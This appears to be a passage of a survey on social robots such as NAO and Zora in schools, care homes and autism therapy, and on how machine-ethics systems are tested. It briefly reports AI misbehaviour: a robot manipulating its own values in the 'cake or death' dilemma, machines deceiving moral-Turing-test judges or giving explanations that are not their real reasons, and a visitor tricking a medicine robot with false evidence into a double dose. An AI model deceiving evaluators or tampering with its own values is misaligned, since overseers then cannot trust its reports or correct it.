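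Without a list of expected answers, NAO's built-in software recognised no sentences correctly. The best alternative, from Google, recognised about 18% of the 222 sentences in which children told the story freely, even when the researchers ignored small grammatical errors. Google's software also gave each result a confidence score. Kennedy and colleagues could raise the accuracy to almost 50% by keeping only the results with the highest scores, but this left just 36 sentences.

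Speech recognition has since improved. Janssens, Verhelst and colleagues (2024), in *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran the same recordings through newer systems. OpenAI's Whisper recognised 60.3% of the sentences, again allowing small slips, compared with 20.3% for the best system in 2017. Google's system had got worse, at 14.7%. These figures are for the studio microphone. The newer systems still did worst with NAO's microphone, which picks up noise from the motors and fan. Whisper could produce a transcript in less than a second on a graphics processor, but its largest version needed about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for conversation.

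Speech recognition was less accurate for very short utterances. Whisper got only 48% of single spoken numbers right, often because the recording was too short for it to detect any speech. Giving a version of Whisper a hint that a number was coming raised this to 88%. "No", "stop" and "ow" are as short as "two", and a robot with any moral rule about children most needs to recognize words like these. A hint works in a quiz because the program knows to expect a number, but developers can't anticipate every complaint a child might make.

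Janssens and colleagues expect language models to correct many small errors, which seems right for some of them. When the transcript has a dog standing in front of "the norse", the model can infer that the child meant a horse. But Kennedy and colleagues give an example in which "he found the dog" became "he found the frog". Both versions make sense, so the model would have no basis for correcting it.

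### A rule about distress

A robot that mishears a child can also treat the child unfairly. Sofia Serholt, a Swedish researcher, has studied breakdowns between children and robot tutors and traced them to robots that missed a misunderstanding, gave confusing help, or treated children inconsistently and unfairly. A teacher who marks a correct answer wrong may see the child's face fall and check, but a robot that has only the mistaken transcript can't detect the error, so a person has to step in.

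Software that reads faces would help classroom robots, but Belpaeme and Tanaka wrote in 2021 that it could handle only rather explicit signals, such as strong facial expressions and gestures, and often struggled to interpret them in context. Robots can show emotion far more easily than they can recognize it. Science News' *Robots are becoming classroom tutors. But will they make the grade?* describes Minnie, a reading companion from the University of Wisconsin–Madison that responds emotionally to the story as a child reads aloud. A child who has watched Minnie react to a sad page might reasonably expect the robot to notice when the child is sad.

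Suppose a school gives a NAO the rule "if a child is upset, stop the exercise and fetch a teacher". A girl starts crying, and the robot detects this and stops. But the boy next to her is upset too, and has gone quiet, because she has been whispering insults at him all morning. She started crying when he finally answered back. The robot has detected only one of the two upset children and has no information about why either is upset. If it comforts the girl and asks the boy to be kind, it treats him unjustly even though it has followed a decent rule.

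Better moral reasoning wouldn't fix this, because the robot would still be reasoning from an incomplete description of the quarrel. In Malle's terms, it has a norm but lacks much of the moral cognition people use to recognize when the norm applies.

A robot that stops and fetches a teacher whenever anyone cries could still be useful, as long as it leaves the rest to the teacher. It would miss every child who suffers quietly. This behavior is a safety feature, much like a smoke alarm, and Moor would probably class it as implicit ethics.

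### Children who follow the robot

A robot's poor judgement matters more because children can be swayed by what it tells them. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues had NAO robots give wrong answers to easy visual questions in front of adults and children who also had to answer. The children tended to go along with the robots' answers, while the adults resisted them.

Going along with a robot isn't always harmful, since it might get a child to practise longer or wash his hands. But a robot can influence children even when it is wrong. A NAO that has misheard a correct answer can talk a child out of it, and a NAO that repeats a cruel remark from a badly chosen language model can make the remark seem acceptable. A human teacher can also be wrong, but her influence is checked in ways the robot's isn't, because she can notice puzzled faces, reconsider and apologise, and the school can hold her to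 account.

The experiment doesn't show that children would adopt a robot's moral opinions, or keep them after the robot had gone. Its questions had obvious visual answers, unlike questions about how to treat a classmate. The adults' resistance here also doesn't mean that robots can't influence adults. In Jackson and Williams's study, Pepper's question about which computer to knock over seemed to influence adults, perhaps because people notice a false statement more readily than an assumption in a question.

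Belpaeme and Tanaka cite research in which children disclosed more about bullying to a robot than on an anonymised form, and suggest that a robot could pass on selected information to staff if the child agreed. This could help a child whom nobody else had reached. But a young child may not understand what she is agreeing to, and sometimes an adult would have to act even if she refused. Speech software that gets four sentences in ten wrong is also a weak basis for accusing another pupil.

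### What teachers worry about

Ilona Buchem told AACE that teachers and students at her Berlin university have raised concerns about privacy, data security, the loss of human connection, and whether the robots are reliable. Some are uneasy because they don't know how a robot works. These concerns are partly about responsibility, since a school that lets a robot record what students confide in it has to decide who may hear that information and who is accountable for mistakes.

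School teachers have raised more practical objections in the surveys that Belpaeme and Tanaka summarise. They say a robot might disrupt lessons, add to their workload, or be available only to privileged pupils. Many also fear that it would harm relationships between children, or teach them its own rigid way of dealing with people. They worry much less about losing their jobs. In a British survey of primary teachers, 57% thought robots could help with science, technology and mathematics, but only 13% thought them suitable for the humanities and arts.

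Most of these teachers had never worked with a social robot, so films may have shaped their answers. Belpaeme and Tanaka say that teachers who have worked with one tend to be very positive, but describe this evidence as anecdotal. Teachers who volunteer for a robot trial probably liked the idea already.

The roboticists worry less about attachment than the teachers do. Belpaeme and Tanaka think that emotional bonds with robots can support children, who can like a robot while understanding that it is a machine. Buchem considers bonding neither good nor bad in itself, but she warns that students may rely too heavily on the robot. She recommends showing them the sensors and the programming, because people often expect more than the robot can do. University students can follow such an explanation. The L2TOR team told its five-year-olds to speak loudly and clearly to the face of their robot, Robin,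 even though it had large ears. This instruction was honest and useful, but a child could easily conclude from it that Robin was slightly hard of hearing and otherwise understood everything.

### Why the promised robots have not arrived

Christoph Bartneck, who has worked in robotics for about 25 years, blames exaggeration for much of the gap between promise and reality. In his podcast talk *Where Are The Robots We Were Promised?* (2024), he recalls a robot housemaid that the BBC showed in 1966. Its inventor said he needed only a million pounds to finish it, but hidden operators were controlling it. Bartneck compares this with a recent video of Tesla's humanoid Optimus folding a shirt, in which a person just outside the frame controlled its movements.

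He also criticizes his own profession. Grant applicants have to predict what their work will do for society, and he says anyone who made only realistic predictions would not get funded. This is one man's experience, told for laughs in a bar, but it suggests asking who was controlling any robot that seems impressive. The better classroom studies report this, and the L2TOR manuscript states exactly what the hidden researcher did.

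Belpaeme and Tanaka offer a more economic explanation. Publishers won't write lessons for robots that few schools own, and schools won't buy robots with few lessons. Teacher training doesn't cover robots either. Their technical forecast has dated quickly. They called unconstrained dialogue with a robot technically impossible and expected tutors that relied on it to be decades away. By 2023, Buchem's laboratory had a NAO that conversed through ChatGPT.

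The ability to hold a conversation removed only one of the obstacles to using robots in classrooms. Buchem still lists the purchase price, repairs, software updates, internet connections, technical staff and the time needed to design lessons. She also says that her robots cannot replace a teacher and that teachers should stay at the centre of the classroom.

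## What roboticists found with robots in care and therapy

In real care homes and clinics that have used NAO, staff picked the activity, stayed in the room and sometimes typed the words that the robot spoke. Residents and patients got some exercise, entertainment and practice at social skills, while the people running the robot made the moral judgements. Machine ethicists, by contrast, usually imagine a care robot that works alone, like the Andersons' hypothetical EthEl.

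### Zora in Dutch nursing homes

Zora is a NAO robot running care software from the Belgian company Zorabots. In *Two-Year Use of Care Robot Zora in Dutch Nursing Homes*, Huisman and Kort (2019) followed its use through 2016 and 2017 at 15 locations of 14 care organisations around Utrecht. Each location could use the robot as it liked. Most organisations used it once or twice a week, usually with groups. Zora led exercises, danced, played songs for people to join in with, and ran quizzes and bingo.

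Students observed 245 clients in 39 activities with the robot Zora and scored each person's mood and involvement before, during and after. In the one session that Huisman and Kort show in detail, five of the six people became more involved and the sixth did not change. The scores can't establish how much good the robot did, because not all the students followed the instructions and nobody ran the same activities without Zora for comparison. One student joined in to encourage the clients, and another noticed that the clients kept looking at the observer.

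The most striking benefit came in one-to-one sessions, where a client who had not spoken for a while began talking to Zora. A care worker had to type everything the robot said, quickly and without mistakes for the conversation to flow. The client was in effect talking to the care worker, in a Wizard of Oz arrangement outside the laboratory.

Two thirds of the staff who answered questions about their work said they had more fun because of the robot Zora. Staff also complained that it misunderstood people. "Our clients have better hearing than Zora," one said. Other complaints were that it took too long to start and fell over unexpectedly when moving.

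| What staff rated | Average in 2016 (19 people) | Average in 2017 (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 2.46 |
| Ease of use | 3.58 | 3.02 |
| Ease of learning | 4.99 | 4.81 |
| Satisfaction | 3.89 | 3.04 |
| Effect on clients | 4.54 | 3.71 |

With so few respondents, any one of these drops could be due to chance, but all five scores went down. Huisman and Kort think staff became frustrated because improvements took longer than expected. Even so, almost every organisation carried on with Zora in 2017 without further subsidy, which suggests that managers saw more promise in it than the usefulness scores reflect.

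### What the robot cost in staff time

Melkas, Hennala and colleagues (2020), in *Impacts of robot implementation on care personnel and clients in elderly-care institutions*, studied Zora's first ten weeks in two care homes and a geriatric rehabilitation hospital in Lahti, Finland. About 60 clients and 50 care workers took part. The researchers observed 27 sessions of about an hour each and interviewed 35 care workers but only five clients, so they learned far more about the staff's views than the clients'.

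Zora got some people moving. An occupational therapist saw one person, who otherwise never raised their feet, do so when the robot calmly demonstrated the exercise. Clients also talked more, to the robot and to the staff. One instructor liked that Zora never got tired and did not take it personally when someone refused to hold it.

Using Zora didn't save caregivers time. A session needed two of them, one for the robot and one for the client, and at least one always stayed because the researchers' safety rules forbade leaving anyone alone with Zora. One caregiver kept putting off using the robot because a spare 15 minutes was never enough. Some staff thought it was a waste of money, and colleagues who disapproved of it quietly avoided bringing patients to its sessions. Caregivers who used it heard comments like "Isn't the patient more important?"

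That is a moral objection, and a fair one on a busy ward, where staff who spend an hour on the robot have an hour less for care. The objection also reached the public. *Robots do not replace a nurse with a beating heart* (Tuisku, Pekkarinen and colleagues, 2018) examined the publicity around Lahti's robot and the arguments people made about it. Melkas and colleagues report that care workers had to defend the purchase. Many sceptical staff changed their minds after seeing clients enjoy the sessions, and the Lahti units were still occasionally borrowing Zora in 2019.

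Clients' enjoyment may depend on having company. *Smart Environments and Social Robots for Age-Friendly Integrated Care Services* describes a trial of NAO as an exercise tutor that could correct older people's movements without an operator. The participants did not prefer the robot, partly because it had poor social skills and partly because exercising with it felt like a private lesson instead of a social event.

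### NAO in autism therapy

Therapists have used NAO with autistic children for longer and tested it more rigorously. They hoped children would find it easier to practise skills such as imitating, taking turns and following another person's gaze with a robot, because it behaves more simply and predictably than a person.

The review *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* covers two trials in which adding NAO to an existing therapy improved the results. Another review, *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood*, includes a trial with toddlers, some of whom got worse during the robot sessions. *Enhancing Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children*, a more recent trial, compared NAO-assisted therapy with standard speech therapy.

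The largest project was DREAM, which the European Commission funded from 2014 to 2019. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports DREAM's two randomised trials. The first took place in clinics, and the second used a simpler set-up meant for schools and homes.

| Children | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Group therapy with NAO or without it | Social and emotional skills improved more with NAO |
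| 73 | Behavioural therapy with NAO, the same therapy without it, or standard care | Social communication improved most with NAO |
| 20, aged about 1½ to 3 | NAO sessions or a waiting list | Mixed, so NAO may not suit all young autistic children |
| 37 | NAO-assisted therapy or standard speech therapy, 12 sessions | Promising for communication |
| 69 (DREAM, clinic) | Robot-assisted or conventional therapy, 12 sessions | Equivalent outcomes, with more engagement |
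| 63 (DREAM, simpler set-up) | Robot-assisted or standard therapy, five sessions | Equivalent outcomes |

DREAM's developers called their approach supervised autonomy. Cameras and depth sensors tracked the child's gaze, movements and facial expressions, and the software used this data to propose the robot's next action from a script that therapists had written. A therapist could reject the proposal and choose another action before the robot moved. This safeguard was necessary because the software identified facial expressions correctly only about 64% of the time in realistic conditions. The developers also planned an alarm for ethical problems, but in the version they described in 2019, that part of the system only kept a log.

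Equivalent outcomes don't prove that the robot helped. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) notes that neither trial included a group without therapy, so some of the improvement could have come from the children growing older. The researchers measured engagement by smiles and eye contact, which are good signs in a therapy session but don't show that a child finds it easier to play with classmates. In the second trial, the children imitated the robot better than they imitated a person, so what they do with the robot may not carry over to people.

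*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autistic children's engagement with a robot led to better social abilities with people, and found that it did not. The eight-week home trial involved 40 children aged five to nine and used Qrobot, a consumer product. The result may not apply to NAO, because a commercial robot at home is very different from one that a therapist supervises. But it is a good reason not to treat a child's enthusiasm for a robot as evidence of progress.

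### The puppet in seven French institutions

Clinicians who worked with NAO outside trials were often disappointed. A study published by the French telecommunications company Orange looked at seven institutions that used Ask NAO, a tablet application for running the robot, with autistic children. Staff called the robot a "puppet" and a "big tape recorder", and many thought the manufacturer's claims were a sham. NAO responded only to children who stood in the right place and spoke clearly, which many did not do, so staff had to program each session in advance. One computer specialist estimated that 15 minutes with a child took two hours of preparation.

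The same staff did not want a robot that made more of the decisions. In imitation exercises, they insisted on judging for themselves whether a child had done what they asked, partly because they doubted that NAO could do it correctly. A half-raised arm might be a success for one child but not for another, and they also thought a carer should decide what to expect of each child on a given day.

A psychologist in the study said there was nothing therapeutic about the robot itself, only about how people used it. The trials in which NAO improved an existing therapy fit this view reasonably well, since trained people delivered the therapy in both groups.

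### A listener that does not judge

Many of the French professionals also considered it an advantage that NAO "does not judge". Adults in a British study felt the same. For *Experiences of a Motivational Interview Delivered by a Robot*, Galvão Gomes da Silva, Kavanagh and colleagues (2018) programmed a NAO at the University of Plymouth to interview 20 volunteers who wanted to be more physically active. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor asks questions that lead people to state their own reasons for changing, because hearing themselves give those reasons strengthens their resolve.

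The robot didn't understand anything the volunteers said. It asked scripted questions, such as what might happen if they didn't change anything, and the volunteers tapped its head when they were ready for the next one. The researchers had written each question to make sense after any answer. NAO swayed slightly as if breathing and turned its head to follow the person's face. An earlier team had tried a NAO that responded to people's answers, but it misheard and interrupted them. Those people came away less motivated than people who had only listened to the robot give advice.

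A week later, the volunteers answered written questions about the experience. Some were frustrated when NAO asked about things they had already covered, and several disliked having to tap its head. But many valued being able to talk without interruption or judgement. One woman found the robot "easier to talk to than an actual person", and another preferred it to a doctor who looks bored.

Some volunteers said they had exercised more that week, though others had not. The researchers did not measure activity before or after, and everyone had volunteered because they already wanted to change. The study is therefore better evidence that people felt comfortable talking to NAO than that it improved their health. Their comfort also depended on privacy. The researchers left each person alone with NAO and recorded nothing, because people in a pilot study had said that recording would make them uncomfortable.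 If a robot passed conversations on to an insurer, people would have as much reason to fear judgement as if they were talking to the insurer.

### Does a care robot need moral judgement?

These findings complicate the case for machine ethics in care. Zora and the autism robots made no moral judgements, and the Plymouth robot was popular partly because it made none. One could conclude that care robots work better when they don't make moral judgements.

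But judging a person is different from judging what to do. The volunteers were glad that NAO didn't blame them for being lazy, but they would still have wanted it to react if they had described chest pains and then said they planned to start sprinting. Because the robot followed a script, it would have asked what their first step would be. Galvão Gomes da Silva and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest that a robot could ask permission to offer advice. To do that, it would first have to detect that the plan was dangerous, which this robot couldn't do. The researchers had reduced the risk by telling people with health concerns not to take part.

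NAO expressed no blame because it had no opinions, whereas a good human counsellor holds back blame while listening for signs of trouble. That restraint is part of her moral competence.

How much judgement a robot needs depends on who is with it. In Lahti, a caregiver was always there to notice when Zora confused or upset someone, but a robot in a private home may have no caregiver nearby for most of the day. The Nordic Welfare Centre's *Assessment of climate and social impacts* examines medicine robot services for older people receiving home care in Päijät-Häme, the region around Lahti. If someone at home refuses a dose, the robot or someone working remotely has to decide what to do next. The Andersons designed their principle for this problem, which rarely arises with a robot that runs bingo games.

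### Deception

A robot's friendliness can mislead people even if everything it says is true. Staff in the French institutions worried that some autistic children might think NAO spoke and acted by itself. They took it out of its box in front of the children and said it had been "put away", never that it was sleeping. One boy had often cuddled NAO, but lost interest when he understood that a tablet controlled it. According to his therapist, he had wanted a partner who would say hello back.

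Other staff thought a child could be attached to NAO without mistaking it for a person, much as children love toys. They saw little harm in that, but objected to suggesting that the robot returned the affection. One psychologist thought it unethical to sell Pepper as a robot that had a heart and could cry with people when they were sad.

Dementia makes it harder to be honest with clients about the robot. The Lahti caregivers thought the operator should explain to clients what the robot was doing and why, since, as one said, they were grown-ups and not stupid. But a woman with severe memory loss may forget the explanation within minutes. When a Dutch care worker types Zora's half of a conversation, the woman may believe that the robot itself is asking about her childhood. The defence of this practice is that she is talking again and a kind person is listening. This seems a good defence if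 the care worker uses the robot for the woman's benefit and answers honestly if she asks who is speaking. It would be much weaker if staff used the robot's charm to get her to agree to something she had refused when they asked her themselves.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Designers give robots gestures and eye contact to put people at ease. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a robot behaves badly. Fifty people talked and made decisions with a Pepper robot. Sometimes it gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others.

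The researchers measured how much people said they trusted the robot and how far it influenced their decisions. They also measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, and used a sensor on the forehead to track oxygen levels in the brain.

The robot's mistakes reduced people's trust in it and its influence on them, whether or not it was expressive. But when the expressive robot broke the norms of conversation, people's levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding, rose. The more oxytocin a person had during these mistakes, the less they trusted the robot and the less often they took its advice. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that the rise reflected suspicion, but this correlation doesn't show that oxytocin caused the suspicion.

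In care, a robot's nodding and eye contact won't make up for bad listening. The suspicion was also useful, because suspicious people tended to ignore a robot that gave poor advice. A patient who is ill or confused might not notice poor advice, and would then lack this protection.

### Dignity, control and human contact

*Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018), from Austria's Bioethics Commission, sets out the main worries about care robots. They might reduce human contact, and the commission notes that depriving someone of it can count as a form of abuse. People moved by a machine without being asked may also feel like objects and lose a sense of control over their lives.

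The commission also says that robots can benefit older people by making them less dependent on a caregiver's presence for everyday tasks, and that some would rather have a machine than a stranger help with intimate care. If a woman hates being washed by someone else, a robot might protect her dignity better than a nurse could. The commission adds the condition that the older person must control the technology.

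Zora doesn't meet that condition, because staff decided when to bring it out and what it did. Clients in Lahti could leave a session, but those who had trouble walking needed a caregiver's help. The argument from independence therefore supports robots that do physical work on request, and NAO is too weak for such work. Zora's defenders have to rely on the enjoyment and exercise it provided.

Loss of human contact was not an immediate problem with Zora either, since its sessions brought people together. One client still objected that she or he missed human contact, "and not any toys". The caregivers feared later uses, such as a robot that entertained people all day or kept someone who lived alone company. French staff worried that money spent on robots would no longer be available for carers. The commission found no good evidence that care robots save money, so a home that cuts staff in expectation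 of savings could lose the staff and still not save money.

### Newer robots

The trials of NAO mostly tested technology from the 2010s, even where the results are recent. A language model could now generate the dialogue that Dutch care workers had to type, and better speech recognition would reduce mishearing. Manufacturers of newer humanoids can reasonably claim that their robots converse better than Zora did. To show that the robots also provide better care, manufacturers would need trials that compare the robot with a person leading the same activity and count the time staff spend on preparation. French clinicians discovered how far NAO fell short of its publicity only when they tried to use it.

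Taking the care worker away from the keyboard would also remove a safeguard. If a resident told Zora that she wanted to die, the care worker typing the robot's replies would understand, and could stop the session and sit down with her. A robot that composed its own replies would have to recognise what the resident meant and get help.

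## How the systems have been tested and how they compare

Researchers have tested ethical robots in such different ways that nobody can say which one behaves best. In most cases, they checked whether a robot followed a standard its makers had chosen, in a situation its makers had designed. The table compares six of the systems described so far.

| System | Source of the moral standard | What people must tell it | Possible actions | Who played the human | How researchers measured success | Can it explain itself? |
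|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Andersons' medicine NAO | Cases judged by ethicists | When the dose is due, the likely harm and benefit, and how soon they arise | 3, later 6 | Nobody, since the test used written cases | Agreement with five ethicists | Yes, by citing its principle |
| Bristol NAO with an ethical layer | Asimov's laws | Which place is dangerous and where both robots are | Up to 5 | Another NAO | Whether it kept to the laws in four situations | No |
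| Bristol NAO with a verified program | Asimov's laws, as a ranking | The same, plus how close is too close | 2, or 5 during a rescue | Another NAO | Five experiments and a model check | Only through a log |
| Tufts NAO that refuses orders | Researchers' rules about duty and permission | Who may give orders and what is unsafe | Obey or refuse | A person giving orders | A demonstration | Yes, in prepared replies |
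| Robot mediator for Parkinson's care | A treatment manual and expert advice | The patient's history and the doctor's instructions | Four kinds of spoken intervention, plus gestures | People in staged videos | Interviews with older viewers | Yes, by citing its rules |
| Gemini with a constitution | Written rules, many of them generated by a model | The instruction and a picture or description of the scene | Accept or reject the instruction | Nobody | Match with people's answers | Yes, but the reason it gives may not be the real one |

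The results in the table can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The Andersons' 88% measures agreement with ethicists, while the Bristol robots succeeded if they did what their own code ranked highest. When the verified NAO walked into danger because it had been ordered to, that counted as a success, though a panel of ethicists might well have judged it a mistake.

The systems also differ in how much of the moral reasoning people did beforehand. People told the medicine robot and the Bristol robots what the dangers were, whereas Gemini had to work them out from a picture or description. Working them out is harder, but Gemini only had to judge the instruction, not carry it out.

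### What surveys of the field found

These six are fairly well-tested examples. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched for every system that someone had built, or described in enough detail to build, with ethical behaviour as its main purpose. They found 49 papers describing 48 machines, counting software without a body as a machine.

Their classification has 50 entries. Fifteen of these systems follow rules or duties, nine judge actions by their consequences, and two work case by case without general principles. Another 12 combine theories, four let the user choose a theory, and eight fit no category. None relies on virtue ethics alone, probably because a rule about actions is easier to program than a trait such as courage.

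Over half of the systems had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a worked example. Sixteen had been tested against the judgements of experts or ordinary people, or against a set of laws. About a quarter of the researchers used a robot, real or simulated. Nearly 35% of the systems could explain their output, but only 27% could process their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to convert at least part of the situation into a form the program could use.

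Tolmeijer and colleagues also found that the field had no benchmarks, few shared data sets and no agreement on what the correct output would be. They suggest that experts in each domain, such as nursing, collect typical cases and agree on the answers. Researchers could then give two medicine robots the same cases and compare them.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) compared ten systems in more detail. Three had been evaluated in studies with people and five in simulations, including two evaluated both ways. The other four had been evaluated in neither way. Only one system could keep learning after its designers had finished it. A robot that can't do this may become outdated if the people around it change their minds about what is acceptable.

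According to Nallur, researchers most often test such systems on dilemmas, and four are common:

- In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people on one track or one person on another, and the driver must choose the track.
- In the burning room, a robot must decide whether to risk destruction to save an object without knowing how much its owner values it.
- In "cake or death", a robot is unsure whether it should bake a cake or kill someone, and may manipulate its own values to avoid the hard choice.
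- In the lying dilemma, a health care robot discovers that lies and guilt get its patient to exercise.

Engineers like dilemmas because they can give the same one to many programs. But a dilemma already describes the options and what is at stake, so a program can resolve it without being able to recognise a moral problem in its surroundings. The trolley problem is also a poor guide to care work, where a robot is much more likely to face a patient who doesn't want her pills. The lying dilemma is closer to a situation a care robot might face.

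A more recent survey suggests that testing is still weak. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) found no standard way to measure performance, and many researchers had made up their own criteria. Nearly half of the papers about systems with built-in principles had no evaluation. Most papers about systems that learn from examples included one, probably because a data set of human judgements provides answers to compare against.

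The two surveys' figures for untested systems can't show whether the field has improved, because the surveys cover different kinds of systems, include some of the same papers, and count informal walk-throughs differently. Zhong and colleagues describe some newer tools, including a simulated electricity grid on which researchers can compare programs that learn to share energy fairly, and a public collection of dilemmas. Many of these tools are not yet widely used, and a grid simulation wouldn't show whether a NAO can tell that someone is upset.

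Even the classifications are disputable. Tolmeijer and colleagues list the Bristol NAO as consequentialist because it compares predicted outcomes, while Zhong and colleagues list it as rule-based because it follows Asimov's laws. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the robot uses predictions to decide which action best satisfies a rule. A count of "theories used" doesn't show this combination.

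### Why ordinary reasoning software is not enough

In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher argue that robot ethics would be hard to program even if philosophers agreed on a theory. Engineers couldn't simply apply an existing reasoning program to the chosen theory.

Their first reason is that a moral decision usually involves several aims that can't easily be reduced to one number. Many standard programs search for the action that scores highest on a single measure. In the abstract, that measure might be human well-being, but nobody knows how to write a formula for it. Designers therefore break it down into features such as safety, privacy and autonomy, and then have to decide how to balance them.

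Dennis and Fisher think existing software for balancing several aims is tempting but unsuitable, because it makes the robot's decisions harder to understand and verify. People may put up with a satnav that chooses a strange route without explanation, but they are less likely to accept a robot that reveals something private about them and can't explain why.

Written rules are easier to inspect, but they get complicated. The Andersons' later NAO chooses among only six actions, yet its principle divides the possible differences between two actions into 13 regions, each with its own combination of ethical features. Designers can make mistakes both in stating such rules and in programming them.

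The robot also needs evidence about each feature, and how it should get that evidence depends on the feature. The Bristol robots ran simulations to predict whether someone would reach a dangerous place. A simulation of movement can't establish whether a patient's refusal is free, or whether her daughter may be told about her diagnosis. To judge the refusal, the robot might have to ask questions and assess the answers. To decide whether the daughter may be told, it would need information about the patient's wishes and her family.

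Dennis and Fisher found that researchers had hardly explored how robots gather the evidence they reason from. In the systems they examined, the robot either gathered evidence in a very simple way or received it from the experimenters. For example, Arkin's original governor for weapons depended on accurate identification of targets in the confusion of war, but his case studies supplied suitable information in advance. Supplying the information lets researchers test the reasoning separately, but success in such a test is weak evidence of how the whole robot would perform.

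People may also deliberately give a robot false evidence. Gordon Briggs, who helped build the NAO that refuses orders, points out in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that choosing correctly in a well-formed moral problem isn't enough if people can trick the robot. A visitor who wants a patient sedated might tell the medicine robot that the last dose was never given, and the robot could then give a double dose.

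Sometimes the robot should look for more evidence before acting. Dennis and Fisher imagine a robot in a smoker's home. It should check that the owner knows the risks of smoking and, if so, leave the owner alone from then on. A program that only approves or blocks proposed actions can't do this, because it has no way to find out what the owner knows.

Time is another constraint, since a robot that advises a committee might have minutes to reason, but one that has to stop a fall has a fraction of a second. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a real-time system for robots that move objects. It would continuously estimate the ethical risk and check that the robot's actions complied with explicit rules.

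Formal verification is much slower. Nallur reports that checking four properties of a program for an unmanned aircraft took four days. That is acceptable for a single check before the aircraft flies, but nobody can repeat the check in flight if the aircraft enters a situation outside the model.

Dennis and Fisher propose using separate programs to gather evidence about safety, privacy, autonomy and so on, each by a suitable method. An "ethical arbiter" would then compare the options according to written rules. Engineers could verify the arbiter without verifying every camera and microphone. They could also replace one source of evidence, such as an old speech recogniser, without rewriting the rules. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that this design doesn't solve any of the problems they list, but it makes it easier to see which part of the robot each problem belongs to.

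### Whose judgement should count as correct

Even an arbiter that works perfectly needs the right rules, and researchers need a standard to decide whether its choices are good. They usually compare the robot's choices with human judgement or the law. Tolmeijer and colleagues find problems with both.

Ordinary people's views differ between cultures, and wide agreement doesn't make a view right, since many people once agreed that slavery was acceptable. Ethicists have thought more about moral questions but disagree on fundamental ones. The law is more definite but doesn't cover most everyday conduct. Lying is usually legal, for example, yet people would be outraged by a robot that constantly lied to them.

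Like the Andersons, Tolmeijer and colleagues think these difficulties matter less for robots with mundane jobs. But a mundane job can include hard decisions. A nurse, for example, might have to decide several times a week whether to press a patient who has refused treatment.

The required level of agreement is also unclear. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) says that a machine passes the Andersons' test if a "significant number" of its answers match an ethicist's, which is too vague to serve as a pass mark. A robot that agrees with ethicists 88% of the time could be dangerous if its mistakes are all failures to call a doctor, though it could be excellent if they are unnecessary reminders.

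### The moral Turing test

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a different test, the moral Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably identify it.

Like the Andersons' test, this test doesn't require agreement on what "ethical" means. Two people with opposite views on euthanasia could both take part, because each only has to decide which answers came from the machine. The Andersons' test depends less on imitation, so it wouldn't matter if the machine's style revealed that it was a machine.

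Allen and his colleagues saw that judges might identify the machine because it consistently acted better than a human would in the same situation. They therefore also considered a comparative version of the test, in which judges decide whether the machine or the human is less moral. The machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than the human.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, applied both tests to GPT-4, then one of the most advanced language models. A representative sample of 299 American adults read moral evaluations written by people and by the model, without knowing at first which were which. They rated the model's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, which is consistent with passing the comparative test. But when asked to identify the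 source of each evaluation, they did significantly better than chance, so the model failed the imitation test.

If people recognised GPT-4 partly because its answers were better, the test has the problem that Allen and his colleagues foresaw, and a machine could improve its result by reasoning worse. People may also have recognised GPT-4 by its vocabulary or the length of its answers, and failing for those reasons would not reflect on its morality. These results also don't show how a robot would behave, because the participants judged only written opinions, and someone can give good moral advice without following it.

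Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz reject the whole approach in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016). They argue that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine, even if the test covers its actions as well as its words. A machine could deceive the judges, or give acceptable answers for bad reasons. It could also pass by behaving as well as a human when it was capable of behaving better. For instance, a robot that can watch every patient on a ward at once shouldn't be excused for missing a fall that a busy nurse would also have missed.

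They would replace the test with verification, by which they mean designing the robot so that people can follow how it makes decisions and stating its norms explicitly in the program. Examiners could then check whether those norms determine what it does. The verified Bristol NAO comes close to this, as does the Tufts NAO, which Scheutz helped build. Gemini's constitution meets only part of the requirement, because its norms are explicit but the process that applies them is not.

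Their criticism of imitation is convincing, but verification can't entirely replace human judgement, because someone still has to choose the norms. The Andersons' method consults ethicists to make that choice, while verification is better for checking that the robot follows the norms.

Passing a test in one setting also doesn't show that the robot will cope in another. *Issues in robot ethics* (Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, 2015) notes that a system can always fail a moral Turing test outside the context it was designed for. The medicine robot would fail at once if a judge asked it about a broken promise between friends. This failure is a good reason not to call the robot a general moral agent, but it wouldn't matter to a hospital, which would need to know how the robot handles refusals, including those its designers didn't expect.

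The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*. He published a further defence in 2025, after a critical discussion by Diane Proudfoot.

### Whether people hold robots to human standards

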